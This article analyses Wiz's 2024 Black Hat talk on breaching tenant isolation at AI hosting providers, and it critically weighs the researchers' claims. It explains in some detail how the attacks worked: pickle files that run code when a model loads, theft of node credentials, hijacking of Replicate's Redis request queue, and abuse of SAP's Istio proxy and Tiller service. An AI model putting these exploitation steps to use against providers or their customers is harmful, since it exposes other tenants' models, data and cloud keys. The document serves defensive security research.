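# "Isolation or Hallucination?": the 2024 Black Hat talk on hacking AI infrastructure providers

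## The talk and the services it examined

Hillai Ben-Sasson and Sagi Tzadik, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz, gave the talk *Isolation or Hallucination? Hacking AI Infrastructure Providers for Fun and Weights* on 7 August 2024 at Black Hat USA, a large annual security conference in Las Vegas. It covers AI-as-a-service providers, companies that store, train or run AI models for customers on their own machines. Over the previous year, the two researchers and their colleagues had broken into three such services, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, starting each time as ordinary customers.

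"Isolation or Hallucination?" argues that a customer's model is in practice a program, so a provider that runs customers' models is running untrusted code. If many customers share the same machines, the provider needs strong barriers between customers. Those barriers failed at all three services.

In the title, "Isolation or Hallucination?" refers to language models' tendency to "hallucinate", or confidently state something false. The speakers were asking whether the isolation that customers rely on is real. "For fun and weights" plays on "for fun and profit", a phrase long used in the titles of hacking papers. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and they account for most of its commercial value.

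### Why customers share machines

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. In a later talk, *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) called GPUs "the one common factor between all AI providers". Providers buy these expensive chips and rent them out. Laliberte and Nachreiner (2024) explained in *BlackHat 2024 Day 1 Recap*, a podcast from the security company WatchGuard, that this business exists because not everyone can afford to buy 10,000 Nvidia GPUs. A customer who sends a model a few hundred questions a day may keep a GPU busy for only minutes. An idle GPU earns nothing, so the provider has a strong incentive to let many customers take turns on the same equipment.

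Hugging Face is the best known of the three services. Laliberte compared it to GitHub, the site where programmers publish code, because people upload models there for others to use. Holmes reported in *Hugging Face Confronts a New Security Flaw; Creators Share Their AI Skepticism* that some 50,000 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google, used it in spring 2024. The company also runs models. Wiz studied its Inference API, which lets visitors try a model without installing anything; its Inference Endpoints, which run models for customers' own products; and Spaces, which hosts whole AI applications.

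Replicate, a start-up, sells a similar service. Customers browse public models, train them further for their own purposes or upload private ones, then send them questions over the internet. SAP, the German business-software company, offers AI Core to firms that want to develop, train and run models in its cloud. AI Core connects to customers' databases and cloud accounts to get training data, and it holds the access keys to them.

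### A model and its neighbours

Suppose a small insurer has trained a model on its past claims. It uploads the model to a provider, sends in a new claim and asks whether the claim looks fraudulent. The provider runs the model on the claim to get an output, a step called inference.

The insurer is a tenant, one of several customers who share the provider's machines. Tenant isolation means the barriers that stop one tenant from reaching another's data or programs. The usual barrier is the container, a packaged program with a restricted view of the machine it runs on. A program in the insurer's container can see the insurer's files but no other tenant's. But the containers on a machine share a single operating-system kernel, the core program that controls memory, disks and network. A flaw in the kernel, or a careless setting around it, can allow a container escape, in which a program breaks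 out of its container into the host machine.

Providers with thousands of containers usually manage them with Kubernetes, open-source software that assigns programs to machines. Wiz's publications use its terms. A node is one machine, a cluster is a group of machines managed together, and a pod is a set of containers that run together on one node. The insurer's model might run in a pod beside a small helper container, written by the provider, that fetches incoming questions. The two containers have separate files but share a network. Development teams often do not know that containers in a pod share a network, according to *The risk in malicious AI models*, Wiz's report on Replicate. The shared network was important in the Replicate case.

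On the podcast, Laliberte compared a pod to a virtual machine, which overstates how isolated a pod is. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. Pods on the same node ordinarily share the node's kernel, so an intruder has one less barrier to get through.

Another tenant could upload a malicious model, built to run its maker's code when the provider loads or uses it. If that code escapes its pod onto the node, and the insurer's pod runs on the same node, the attacker may be able to read or change the insurer's model, which is called cross-tenant access. The node also holds credentials for the software that manages the cluster, and the attacker can often use them to reach other machines, which security researchers call lateral movement.

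An attacker could also word a claim so that the model assesses it wrongly, or get the model to output a database command that the insurer's software then runs. Wiz distinguishes these attacks on the model and the application from attacks on the infrastructure that runs the model. The talk covers only attacks on the infrastructure.

### What an intruder would want there

The abstract lists private models, weights, datasets and users' prompts. The insurer's weights encode what its model learned from years of claims, which a competitor would otherwise have to gather and pay to train on. Its dataset consists of those claims, and each prompt contains a policyholder's personal details.

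Credentials may be more valuable than any of these, since they let an intruder into systems outside the provider. Wiz's *SAPwned*, the report on SAP AI Core, describes gaining access to keys for customers' accounts at Amazon, Microsoft Azure and SAP's own database service. An intruder who can write data as well as read it can also mount a supply-chain attack, tampering with software or models that others will later download or run. Ben-Sasson and Tzadik said in their abstract that they could have planted backdoors in popular models this way.

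TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) reports that Hugging Face detected suspicious activity in Spaces in June 2024, two months before the talk, and had to reset keys and tokens.

Wiz's public statements do not make fully clear how much data its own team took. "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts", Ben-Sasson told TechTarget, naming models, datasets and code. The written reports are more cautious. The one on Hugging Face mostly describes what an attacker could have reached, and those on Replicate and SAP state that no customer data was compromised. At Replicate, the researchers planned to prove the attack using a second account of their own. At SAP, they read their own stored keys, though they also listed folders that belonged to other customers. The "millions" figure is best read as the number of artifacts the team could have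 reached rather than the number it copied.

### Why opening a model file can run code

While the insurer's model is in use, it is held in a computer's memory as nested Python objects, which contain tables of numbers with names and settings attached. To save or send the model, a program has to convert these objects into a sequence of bytes, which another program later uses to rebuild them. Pickle, a file format that comes with Python, has long been a common way of doing this for models.

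A pickle file holds a list of small instructions that the loading program carries out in order, such as starting a list, putting a number in it, and filing the list under a name. This is harmless for plain numbers and text. But programmers also define their own kinds of object, and the designers of pickle could not know in advance how to rebuild every one of them. So the format includes instructions that amount to "find the function with this name and call it with these values". In a legitimate file, the function puts a table of weights back together. An attacker can name a different function, such as one that passes a command to the operating system, and the loader will call that instead.

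All this happens while the file is opening, before the model has answered anything, and the model may work properly afterwards. Wiz's doctored copy of GPT-2, an old OpenAI language model, still answered ordinary questions normally.

The danger of pickle files was publicly known in 2024. Python's documentation warns against opening pickles from untrusted sources, and Hugging Face scanned uploaded pickles and marked the ones it judged dangerous. Wiz found that Hugging Face still ran those files because so many of its users relied on the format. Marking a file as dangerous helps people decide whether to download it, but doesn't protect a provider's machine that loads the file.

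An attacker can also use a pickle against a service's customers. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a flaw, since fixed, in Google's software for its Vertex AI service. An attacker could hijack another customer's model upload and poison it to run code in the part of the service that handled that customer's requests.

Safetensors, the other prominent format on Hugging Face, closes this hole because it stores a model's numbers without instructions for calling functions. Replacing pickle would not answer Wiz's whole argument, however. Replicate's customers uploaded entire containers, which could include any code they chose, and SAP's customers submitted training jobs, which are themselves programs. Running customers' code was the product at both services, so a different file format could not have removed the need to do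 it.

### Three reports and a talk

Wiz's researchers had specialised in isolation flaws in cloud services before they turned to AI. Ben-Sasson and Tzadik spoke for a team of five. Nir Ohfeld, Ronen Shustin and Wiz's head of research, Shir Tamari, also have bylines on the reports about Hugging Face and SAP.

The Hugging Face report came first, on 4 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*. The Replicate report followed in May, when The Hacker News covered it in *Replicate AI Service* (2024). Wiz published the SAP report on 17 July, three weeks before Black Hat, and used it to announce the talk.

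Wiz already had two more cases when it published its Hugging Face report in April 2024. It had told Replicate about its flaw in January and had sent SAP its first findings on 25 January. The April report suggested that Hugging Face was not alone, and Tamari said in CTech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face* that the issues "could affect any AI-as-a-service provider". In May, Wiz wrote that Replicate had proved its hypothesis. That is fair if the hypothesis was that the problem extends beyond one company. But it is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because Wiz wrote of reviewing "several leading AI services" without saying how many it had tried and failed to break.

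The abstract names Microsoft Azure beside SAP as a mature cloud company that customers trust with their models, but none of the three reports describes an intrusion into Azure's AI services. When Ben-Sasson and Riancho later mapped Wiz's AI research, they listed Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core under AI-as-a-service. They placed Microsoft elsewhere on the map, for a leak in which its AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of data.

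The material was also presented at POC 2024, a hacking conference in Seoul, under the title *Uncovering Multitenancy Issues in AI-as-a-Service Providers*, with Hugging Face as the case study. The abstract for that version attributes the difficulty to the providers' business model, which requires them to accept untrusted models into an environment shared by many tenants. Ben-Sasson and Tzadik (2025) presented the Hugging Face and Replicate research again in *The Problem with AI Cloud*, at the RSA Conference in San Francisco on 29 April 2025. Ben-Sasson has since given further talks on AI infrastructure, with newer findings.

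No slides or public recording of the Las Vegas session have surfaced. Black Hat (2024) scheduled its session recordings to be online only from 16 August to 16 September of that year. The newsletter tl;dr sec's list, *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*, links slides and videos where it can, but has neither for this talk. This account of what the two men said on stage therefore relies on their abstract, the three written reports, TechTarget's article and interview, and Laliberte's summary on the podcast. Laliberte is the only independent listener who retold the session at any length, and he did so from memory to a co-host who had not been there.

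The rest of the information comes from Wiz, which sells cloud-security software, or from reporters who had spoken to Wiz. Hugging Face had begun using some of that software by the time the first report appeared. The providers' responses are a better check on Wiz's claims. SAP acknowledged the flaws on its website and fixed them, and Hugging Face and Replicate each published an account of what had happened on their systems.

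## How the researchers reached other customers' data on three platforms

On all three platforms, the researchers easily ran their own code using an ordinary customer's account. They had more difficulty finding something from inside the container that other customers also depended on. At Hugging Face, they found the identity of the host machine and a shared store of applications. At Replicate, they found a queue of requests, and at SAP, they found most of the internal network.

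### Hugging Face

The team copied GPT-2 along with the configuration files that tell Hugging Face how to run it. They altered the copy so that loading it would give them a remote command line, then uploaded it as a private model. When they sent it a question through the Inference API, the platform loaded the file and gave them access. They then built a more convenient version that ran a system command whenever a question contained a keyword they had chosen. Laliberte recalled from the talk that these commands ran as root, the account with full rights inside the container.

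The container ran in a pod on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. Each machine Amazon rents out has a metadata service, a local address where programs can look up facts about the machine and get its temporary credentials. The machines in the cluster, called nodes, need these credentials to take part in it. The customer's model didn't need them, but its pod could still reach the address, so the researchers collected the node's credentials.

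To turn the node's credentials into a Kubernetes login, the researchers also needed the cluster's name. After a few failed guesses, they noticed that the credentials by default let them look up details of the company's machines, and that a label on the machines contained the name. They could now log in to the cluster as a node, list all the cluster's pods, and read the secrets (stored passwords and keys) attached to their own pod. Wiz wrote that it used these secrets to prove that lateral movement within the cluster was possible.

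Wiz called the weakness "a fairly common misconfiguration (/ insecure default)" and had already used the same trick as a challenge in a public hacking game. It recommended a setting that limits how many network hops the metadata service's replies can travel, so that they reach the node but not its pods.

Wiz also wrote of using "container escape techniques" at Hugging Face, though the term applies only loosely. In the steps it published, the researchers' code never left its pod. They obtained the node's identity over the network and used it from inside the pod.

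Spaces had a different weakness. A customer supplies a Dockerfile, a file of instructions for building a container and starting a program in it. The researchers first put their code in the instruction that sets the program to run when the container starts. The code ran, but they found the environment "quite restrictive and isolated". So they moved it to an instruction that runs while the platform is building the container, where it ran in a different environment.

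From there they saw a connection to an internal registry where Hugging Face stored finished images, the packaged files used to start containers. The registry also held other customers' images, and the build step had permission to download or replace any of them. An attacker could have replaced a customer's image with a malicious one and waited for the platform to start it. Hugging Face had confined customers' code well at runtime but much less well during the build, although the same customer controls both steps. Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal registries.

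Hugging Face acknowledged "shortcomings of our sandboxed compute environments" and said it had resolved all issues related to the exploit. It said it had also "significantly" segmented the areas where models run, but it still accepted pickle files. It had set up Wiz's software to automatically fix problems detected in its products, mainly in Spaces. Hugging Face gave no dates for its fixes and did not say whether it had looked for earlier intruders. Wiz published no timeline for this case either, so outsiders can't tell how long the weaknesses lasted.

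### Replicate

Replicate's customers use the company's tool, Cog, to package a model with the software it needs and a small web server that receives requests. The researchers used Cog to build a malicious container, uploaded it and made it run their commands through Replicate's interface. According to Laliberte, they had rewritten the script that normally loads the model. Again, they had root access inside the container.

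The team could not use the route from pod to node to cluster that had worked at Hugging Face. The pod running this container, on Google's cloud, had no special privileges, so the team "could not easily escape to the node", as Wiz put it. Replicate had also not given the pod a service account, the identity a pod uses to communicate with the software managing the cluster.

The researchers then examined the network and found an open connection that belonged to no process they could see, so the process that owned it had to be in another container sharing their network. Laliberte identified this as a management container in the same pod. The researchers could read its traffic because they were root and Replicate had left two network privileges switched on. The traffic was unencrypted and went to a server running Redis, a popular program for holding data in memory. Replicate used this server as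 a central queue for customers' requests and the models' responses.

The Redis server required a password for any new connection, and the researchers could not find one in their pod. But the neighbouring container had already logged in, so they used its connection. Computers number the data they send over this kind of connection, and the receiving machine accepts whatever arrives with the right addresses and the next number in sequence. The researchers watched the traffic, worked out the next number and inserted their own commands, which the server carried out as if the neighbouring container had sent them.

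Each request in the queue contained the customer's input, identifiers for the model, some information about the customer, and a field for a webhook, a web address to which Replicate sends updates about the result. To test whether they could interfere with someone else's request, the researchers used a second account of their own. The queue only allowed additions, so they could not edit a request in place. They took the request out, replaced the webhook address with the address of a server they controlled, and put the request back. Their server received the input and then the model's output. They also proved that the server could change the output.

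An attacker could have done the same to any Replicate customer without a container escape. Stronger container isolation would not have helped, because Replicate had put the neighbour's connection within the attacker's isolation boundary. TechTarget's summary of the talk, in which the researchers compromised "the platforms" with malicious models and container escape techniques, is therefore wrong about this attack. A later attack on Replicate, which Ben-Sasson and Riancho presented in 2025, did use a container escape.

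The queue carried questions and answers. The demonstration did not involve model weights, although the talk's title mentions them. Wiz argued that an attacker could have queried customers' private models and so exposed proprietary knowledge, which is serious but different from copying the model itself.

Wiz told Replicate about the flaw in January 2024. According to nickstenning's post on Replicate's blog, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, the company deployed a full mitigation within 24 hours. It encrypted all internal traffic and removed certain network privileges from the containers that run models. Without those privileges, a container cannot read or forge its neighbour's traffic. If a container regained them, the encryption would still prevent it from reading the data or forging a convincing message. Replicate found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

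### SAP AI Core

Customers of SAP AI Core describe a training job in a workflow file, and SAP starts a pod to run whatever code the job contains, so the researchers did not need a malicious model to run their own code there.

SAP restricted these jobs in two ways. Each job ran alongside a proxy that blocked its access to the internal network. The proxy came from Istio, open-source software that directs and filters traffic between the programs in a cluster. The second restriction was an admission controller, which checks the settings of every new pod. It rejected the dangerous settings that the researchers tried first, such as running as root.

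In the first of the five bugs, the admission controller failed to block two other settings. One allowed the job to see the processes of the Istio proxy beside it, where the researchers found an access token for the cluster's central Istio server. The other let them choose the user ID that their job ran under. SAP had blocked root's ID but not Istio's, which is 1337. Istio's filtering rules exempt its own traffic, so a job running under that ID could send traffic without those restrictions. The researchers started scanning the internal network and used the token to learn how SAP had laid it out.

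The second bug was in Loki, a program that collects logs. Anyone on the network could request Loki's full configuration, which included the keys to its Amazon storage. That storage held logs from customers' pods and from AI Core's own services. SAP said the logs from its services were not sensitive.

The third bug the researchers found was that six shared file systems needed no login. Wiz said this Amazon product is public by default to anyone who can reach it over the network, and SAP had not changed the default. The file systems held large amounts of code and training data, sorted into folders by customer number.

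The last two bugs came from Tiller, the server half of an old version of Helm, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes clusters. Tiller also required no login by default. The fourth bug let the researchers query Tiller and get credentials for SAP's image registry and for another internal server that stored software. The credentials gave both read and write access, so an attacker could have copied SAP's internal software or planted malicious code in it.

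The fifth bug was that Tiller also installed any package it received. The researchers sent it a package that started a new pod with administrator rights over the whole cluster. This let them enter other customers' pods and look up the keys that customers had stored with the service. They looked up their own keys and could read them all in plain text, including those for their Amazon account, their SAP database and their account at Docker Hub, a public site for container images. The same search also returned a key belonging to SAP that gave read and write access to its images at Google.

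Only the first bug took much ingenuity. The other four were in internal services that gave data or control to anyone who could reach them. Wiz concluded that SAP had treated its internal network as trusted, and that securing those services could have reduced "a complete service takeover" to a minor incident. *SAP security holes raise questions about the rush to AI* (Schuman, 2024) likewise attributes most of the problems to poor network segmentation or to components that trusted one another without authentication.

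SAP took much longer than Replicate to fix its vulnerabilities. Wiz sent SAP its findings on 25 January 2024, and SAP opened a case two days later. On 16 February SAP fixed the first vulnerability and replaced the relevant secrets. Twelve days after that, Wiz reported that it had bypassed the patch using two new vulnerabilities. SAP deployed fixes for all the reported vulnerabilities on 15 May, 111 days after the first report, and Wiz waited another nine weeks before publishing. The comparison is a little unfair to SAP, which had several services to secure, while Replicate had one attack path to close. Still, the February bypass suggests that SAP at first fixed the particular flaw in the report and left other ways to get the same access.

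SAP made all the repairs on its own systems, and *Vulnerabilities Affecting SAP AI Services*, by the SAP security company Onapsis, told customers that they did not need to change anything. Customers had nothing to do to fix the flaws, but a stolen key to a customer's Amazon account would keep working after SAP had fixed AI Core, until somebody replaced it. The advice is therefore safe only if nobody had found the same route before Wiz did.

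### What the team proved

| | Hugging Face | Replicate | SAP AI Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Altered GPT-2 model; Dockerfile for Spaces | Malicious Cog container | Ordinary training job |
| What held | Confinement of running Spaces applications | Barriers between the pod and the node and cluster | Ban on running as root |
| What failed | Pod could get the node's credentials; build step could overwrite shared images | Shared network, with an unencrypted connection to the central queue | Network filter; internal services without logins |
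| What the team demonstrated | Reading secrets as a node; write access to the shared registry | Intercepting a request from its own second account and altering the answer | Administrator rights; reading its own stored keys |
| What an attacker could have reached | Other customers' models and applications | All customers' prompts and results | Customers' models, data and cloud keys |
| Fix | Before publication on 4 April 2024; no dates given | Within 24 hours, January 2024 | 15 May 2024, after a bypassed patch |

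The "millions" of artifacts that Ben-Sasson mentioned to TechTarget go well beyond what the team demonstrated. In the Replicate report, Wiz wrote only that the vulnerabilities it had found "could have led to the leakage of millions of private AI models and apps". None of the three reports counts the customer files that the team opened, or describes the team opening any.

Other accounts also present what the researchers could do as something they did. In April 2024 Wiz wrote that its researchers "could gain" access to other customers' models at Hugging Face. Wiz later wrote in its incident database that they had managed to "achieve cross-tenant access to other customers' models, spaces and datasets", without adding any evidence. Ben-Sasson and Tzadik's abstract makes a similar claim for every platform. Wiz wrote that its access at SAP "allowed" it to read and modify internal images. Kovacs,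 in *SAP AI Core Vulnerabilities Allowed Service Takeover, Customer Data Access*, wrote that the researchers "managed to read and modify" them. Wiz confirmed that it had write permission, but never described changing an image.

Wiz's Hugging Face report does not include its assurance that no customer data was compromised. Even in the SAP case, that assurance depends on what "compromised" means, since the researchers evidently did not count seeing the names of other customers' files. Most security researchers would agree with that definition, but some of the customers might not.

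The tests on Replicate and SAP are good evidence that other customers' data was exposed, even though the team accessed only its own. Replicate's queue held requests from the team's second account alongside everyone else's, and that account was no easier to attack than a stranger's. At SAP, the administrator rights that gave the team access to its own keys also covered other customers' keys. The evidence for Hugging Face is weaker. Wiz showed that it could obtain secrets and write to the registry, but it did not say what the secrets gave access to or describe a test against a second account.

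## Whether hosting customers' models is a new security problem

The case that Ben-Sasson and Tzadik made at Black Hat can be set out as four premises:

1. Running a customer's model means running code that the customer chose.
2. Providers put many customers on shared systems.
3. Tenant isolation is therefore what protects everyone else's models and data.
4. AI providers are more exposed to a failure of isolation than other cloud services are.

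The first three would apply to any company that rents out computers. Only the last is specific to AI, and Wiz derived it from the first. In its SAP report, Wiz called AI services "more susceptible to tenant isolation vulnerabilities" because they let customers run models and applications, which Wiz considered equivalent to running arbitrary code.

### Is a model code?

Wiz wrote in April 2024 that "AI models in practice are actually code". That is true of a pickle file but not of a Safetensors file, which begins with an index giving the name, shape and position of each table of weights. After the index, the file contains only numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Safetensors as secure and cites independent audits.

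Hugging Face released Safetensors in 2022 and moved the project to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, as it announced in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The foundation also hosts PyTorch, the AI software that did the most to spread the use of pickle.

Most new models now avoid pickle. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues had found them in 44.9% of similarly popular repositories. The drop looks steeper than it was because the earlier count included repositories of every age and went by file extensions alone. The older pickle files are still online, and some new ones are popular, including one from OpenAI that gets 7.2 million downloads a month.

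A provider could scan pickle files and refuse the dangerous ones. In 2024 Hugging Face scanned them but ran them whatever the result. *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, a chapter of the self-published online course *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, calls the scanner "a warning label, not a gate". *PickleFuzzer* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's scanners still served to alert users.

Refusing every flagged file would block many harmless models. Scanners mostly check a pickle's function calls against lists of safe or dangerous functions, but the same function can rebuild a model in one file and attack the machine in another. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or about 25%.

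Scanners also miss attacks. Some malicious files hide a pickle in packaging that PyTorch can unwrap but the three scanners in the study couldn't. The team's own scanner, DITTO, caught all 92 malicious models in a test set the team built, and falsely flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones.

Another defence is to load the pickle but allow only approved functions, as PyTorch has done by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, and 15.4% had at least one model that this loader would reject. Some libraries turn the protection off so that their models keep working.

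### Code outside the weights file

Weights are useless without a program that determines how to combine them. The provider already has that program for common designs, but the inventor of a new design has to supply it, usually as Python files alongside the weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such files in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories. These are only 1.74% of the total, but the number added each month rose from dozens in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. The study's example is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025.

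Hugging Face's loading library, transformers, runs such code only if the user allows it. Two flaws disclosed in 2026 got around that requirement through a model's configuration file, a text file that describes the model's design. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes the first, in which a single field in the file could make the library download and run a stranger's code without the user's permission. This could happen even if the model's weights were in Safetensors format.

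The flaw was in versions released from August 2025 until a fix in March 2026. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations. Pluto Security counted 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix, but the attack also needed an optional package with about 1.7 million downloads in that period. The smaller number is a better guide to how many machines were exposed, though neither is a count of machines.

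OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records the second case. A malicious repository could override the user's refusal when the library loaded LightGlue, a model that matches points between images.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, had already found six previously unknown flaws of this general kind in loading tools advertised as secure. They concluded that safe loading "cannot be guaranteed by the file format". A file that holds only weights can be simple, but one that describes a whole model has to specify which components the loader should build, and an attacker may find a component that can be used for another purpose.

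These were bugs that developers can fix. Replicate's packages and SAP's training jobs are different because the customer's code is supposed to run, whatever format the weights are in. A training job, for example, needs code to read the data, measure the model's errors and adjust the weights.

Wiz's statement that training requires arbitrary code "by definition" is still too strong. A provider can write the training program itself and accept only data from customers. It can also limit uploaded weights to Safetensors files for designs it already supports. Such a provider would not run customers' code, as long as its loading software had no flaws, but it would sell a narrower service than Hugging Face, Replicate or SAP did in 2024. The first premise is true of those three companies because of what they chose to sell.

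### What customers share

The second premise is true of all three, but "shared" can mean several things. Two customers can have separate machines and still share the cluster that manages them, the registry that stores their images or the queue that carries their requests. At Replicate, sharing the queue was enough to expose one customer's requests to another. Google's Vertex AI separates customers more by running their work in separate Google-managed projects.

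The third premise holds if isolation includes every service that handles a customer's model, from upload onwards, but not if it means only the separation between running programs. In the Vertex AI upload attack, described earlier, the attacker didn't need to break out of anything. Google's software put uploads in storage with a predictable name and did not check who owned it. An attacker who had already created storage with that name would receive the victim's model and, in Unit 42's tests, had about 2.5 seconds to replace it before Google's service collected it.

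### "These aren't AI vulnerabilities"

The clearest objection to the fourth premise came from the WatchGuard podcast, recorded at the conference on the day of the talk. Nachreiner, who had not seen the talk, said, "These aren't AI vulnerabilities, so to speak." Laliberte, who had seen it, took it as a set of important lessons about running untrusted programs on Kubernetes, and said his main takeaway was not specific to AI services.

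That view has good precedent. Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape* describes a 2021 attack on Azure Container Instances, a Microsoft service that runs customers' containers and isn't specific to AI. The researchers uploaded a container that exploited an old, publicly known flaw and broke out onto the node. Microsoft had planned for this and gave each customer a separate node. But when a customer asked to run a command in a container, a Microsoft service sent the node an access token that was valid across the whole cluster. With that token, the researchers took control of the cluster, which was running about 100 customers' pods.

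Azure Container Instances is a close parallel to the 2024 cases. Its product was also running customers' code, so doing that can't be what sets AI providers apart from every other cloud service.

Letting customers run their own code does set AI platforms apart from some other cloud services. In January 2022 Wiz reported ExtraReplica, a pair of flaws in Microsoft's hosted PostgreSQL databases. Customers of that service were only supposed to send database queries, so the researchers first had to find a bug that let them run programs on the machine. They could have skipped that step on an AI platform, where customers can already run programs. They then found that they could reach other customers' databases over an internal network, and a badly written certificate check let them log in to one that belonged to a second account of their own.

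The rest of the attack is not necessarily easier on an AI platform. In explaining its choice of the database service, Wiz reasoned that a service would probably be "less strict" inside if its developers did not expect customers to run code. By that logic, AI providers should confine customers' code better than database providers do. The 2024 reports partly support this. All three providers had put some restrictions on customers' code while it ran, and the researchers mostly got through in places where the providers seem not to have expected an attacker, such as the build step at Hugging Face. The exception is Hugging Face's Inference API, which left the node's credentials within reach.

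### What might still be different about AI

Defenders of the fourth premise can point to three other differences. The first is how fast AI providers grew. Wiz wrote that they were "growing faster than any industry before", and both podcast hosts blamed the rush to market. That explanation is plausible for Hugging Face and Replicate, which were young companies facing sudden demand. It explains less about SAP, or about Azure Container Instances, which in 2021 was still using container software from 2016. Nobody in this debate has compared fast-growing AI providers with slower-growing ones. If fast growth is the cause, the problem should shrink as the companies mature.

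The second is the value of what providers hold. They keep many customers' weights, training data and cloud keys in one place, so a single failure can expose a great deal. A failure at a database service can do the same. Holding so much valuable data makes a break-in more damaging and more tempting, but it does not weaken the barriers.

The third is that people handle models as if they were data, and this is the best argument for treating AI hosting as a special case. Anyone who uploads a container knows that it is a program, but a model looks like a large file of numbers. Wiz observed that developers commonly use public models as black boxes. In a survey, Digregorio and colleagues found that labels such as "safe mode" led practitioners to trust loading tools in which the team had found serious flaws.

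This confusion gives an attacker a second way in. In the Azurescape attack, the attacker had to be a customer. On an AI platform, an honest customer can unknowingly download a malicious model from a public site and upload it to the provider. The same can happen with a public container image, but its user at least knows that it contains software.

Even so, the technical flaws are of familiar kinds. Security researchers have publicised the danger of opening untrusted pickles since 2011, according to Kellas and colleagues. Wiz itself called the Hugging Face credential problem a common misconfiguration. The predictable storage name at Vertex AI also had a precedent. On the same day as the Wiz talk, Aqua Security researchers gave a Black Hat talk about predictable names in several Amazon services, most of them unrelated to AI. AI added a new kind of file that people did not expect to contain a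 program, and a large new business that ran those files for strangers.

### Another team's evidence from Google

Unit 42's research on Vertex AI is a useful check because a different team studied a larger and more experienced provider. In November 2024, three months after the talk, *ModeLeak* described Vertex AI's custom training jobs as "essentially code". These jobs ran under a Google-managed identity that could, by default, read all the stored data in the customer's project. In a second attack, the researchers deployed a poisoned model and used it to copy the other models in their test project. They also copied adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model, although Google's interface did not let customers export those models.

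This supports the first premise and shows how much an attacker can steal with a malicious model. Everything the researchers took belonged to one customer's project, so this is not evidence of cross-tenant access. The online course's retelling is wrong to say that the attacker steals "the competitor's model". The likely victim is a company that deploys a stranger's model and has its own stolen as a result.

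Unit 42's *Double Agents* (2026) found similarly broad default permissions in Vertex AI's service for agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. The researchers read all the stored data in the customer's project and downloaded private Google software. They asked Google whether an attacker could alter the software images its service relies on, a change that might have affected every customer. Google replied that its controls prevent this, and Unit 42 accepted the answer and did not describe testing it.

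Of the Vertex AI attacks described here, only the upload hijack crossed from one customer to another, and it did so through a storage mistake. The Google evidence therefore supports Wiz's view that customers' models and jobs can be dangerous code, but gives much less support to the idea that AI providers are unusually bad at keeping customers apart.

### Three successes and no failures

Wiz's three break-ins are hard to generalise from without knowing how many services it tried. Three successes in three attempts would suggest a widespread problem, while three in thirty would suggest that most providers were doing reasonably well.

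Wiz also chooses its targets selectively. For its 2022 database research, it looked for a popular service that held sensitive data, ran inside the cloud company's internal network and offered some way to run code. This is a sensible way to find serious flaws, but the results are a poor guide to how common those flaws are. The article on that research also reports a partial failure. Wiz could not reach other customers on Microsoft's older PostgreSQL service because that service had only the first of the two flaws. None of the three AI reports describes a similar failure.

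Wiz also has a commercial reason to present the problem as industry-wide, because it sells cloud-security software and gained Hugging Face as a user. Unit 42 has a similar interest, since its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, advertises AI-security products in Unit 42's articles. These interests cast little doubt on the flaws themselves, which Hugging Face, Replicate, SAP and Google all acted on, but they are a reason for caution about the fourth premise, which no provider has confirmed and which Wiz introduced with "we believe". To test that premise, a team would have to try equally hard to break into AI platforms and ordinary container services, and publish its failures as well as its successes.

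## What it takes to keep customers apart

Ami Luttwak, Wiz's co-founder and chief technology officer, drew a general lesson from the three break-ins, telling TechTarget, "We think that containerization is not a secure enough barrier between tenants." He argued that container services are prone to misconfiguration and that people keep finding flaws that let them past the barrier.

The 2024 break-ins support the first reason much better than the second. In the steps Wiz published, the researchers bypassed the container without breaking out of it, so a stronger container would not have stopped them by itself.

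### What neighbours still share

A program in a plain container sends its requests, such as opening a file, straight to the host's kernel, which also handles requests from other customers' containers. UT Austin's *OS isolation*, a set of course slides, ranks containers below virtual machines for this reason. The slides also show that isolation depends heavily on settings, since the same tool can start a container with the host's whole disk attached or one with no network and a single read-only folder. A customer who knows only that a provider uses containers therefore knows little about how well it keeps customers apart.

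gVisor, an open-source program from Google, puts its own kernel layer between the customer's program and the host. It handles most requests itself and passes far fewer to the host's kernel, so an attacker has less to work with. A virtual machine goes further by giving each customer a separate kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that divides the physical machine.

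| Barrier | What neighbours still share | Main cost | Complication with GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain container | The host's kernel | Very little | Programs need access to the GPU driver in the shared kernel |
| gVisor | The host's kernel, behind an extra layer | Slower file and network access | GPU commands still reach the shared driver |
| Virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor | Memory for each kernel, and time to start it | Each machine usually needs its own GPU, or a fixed share of one |

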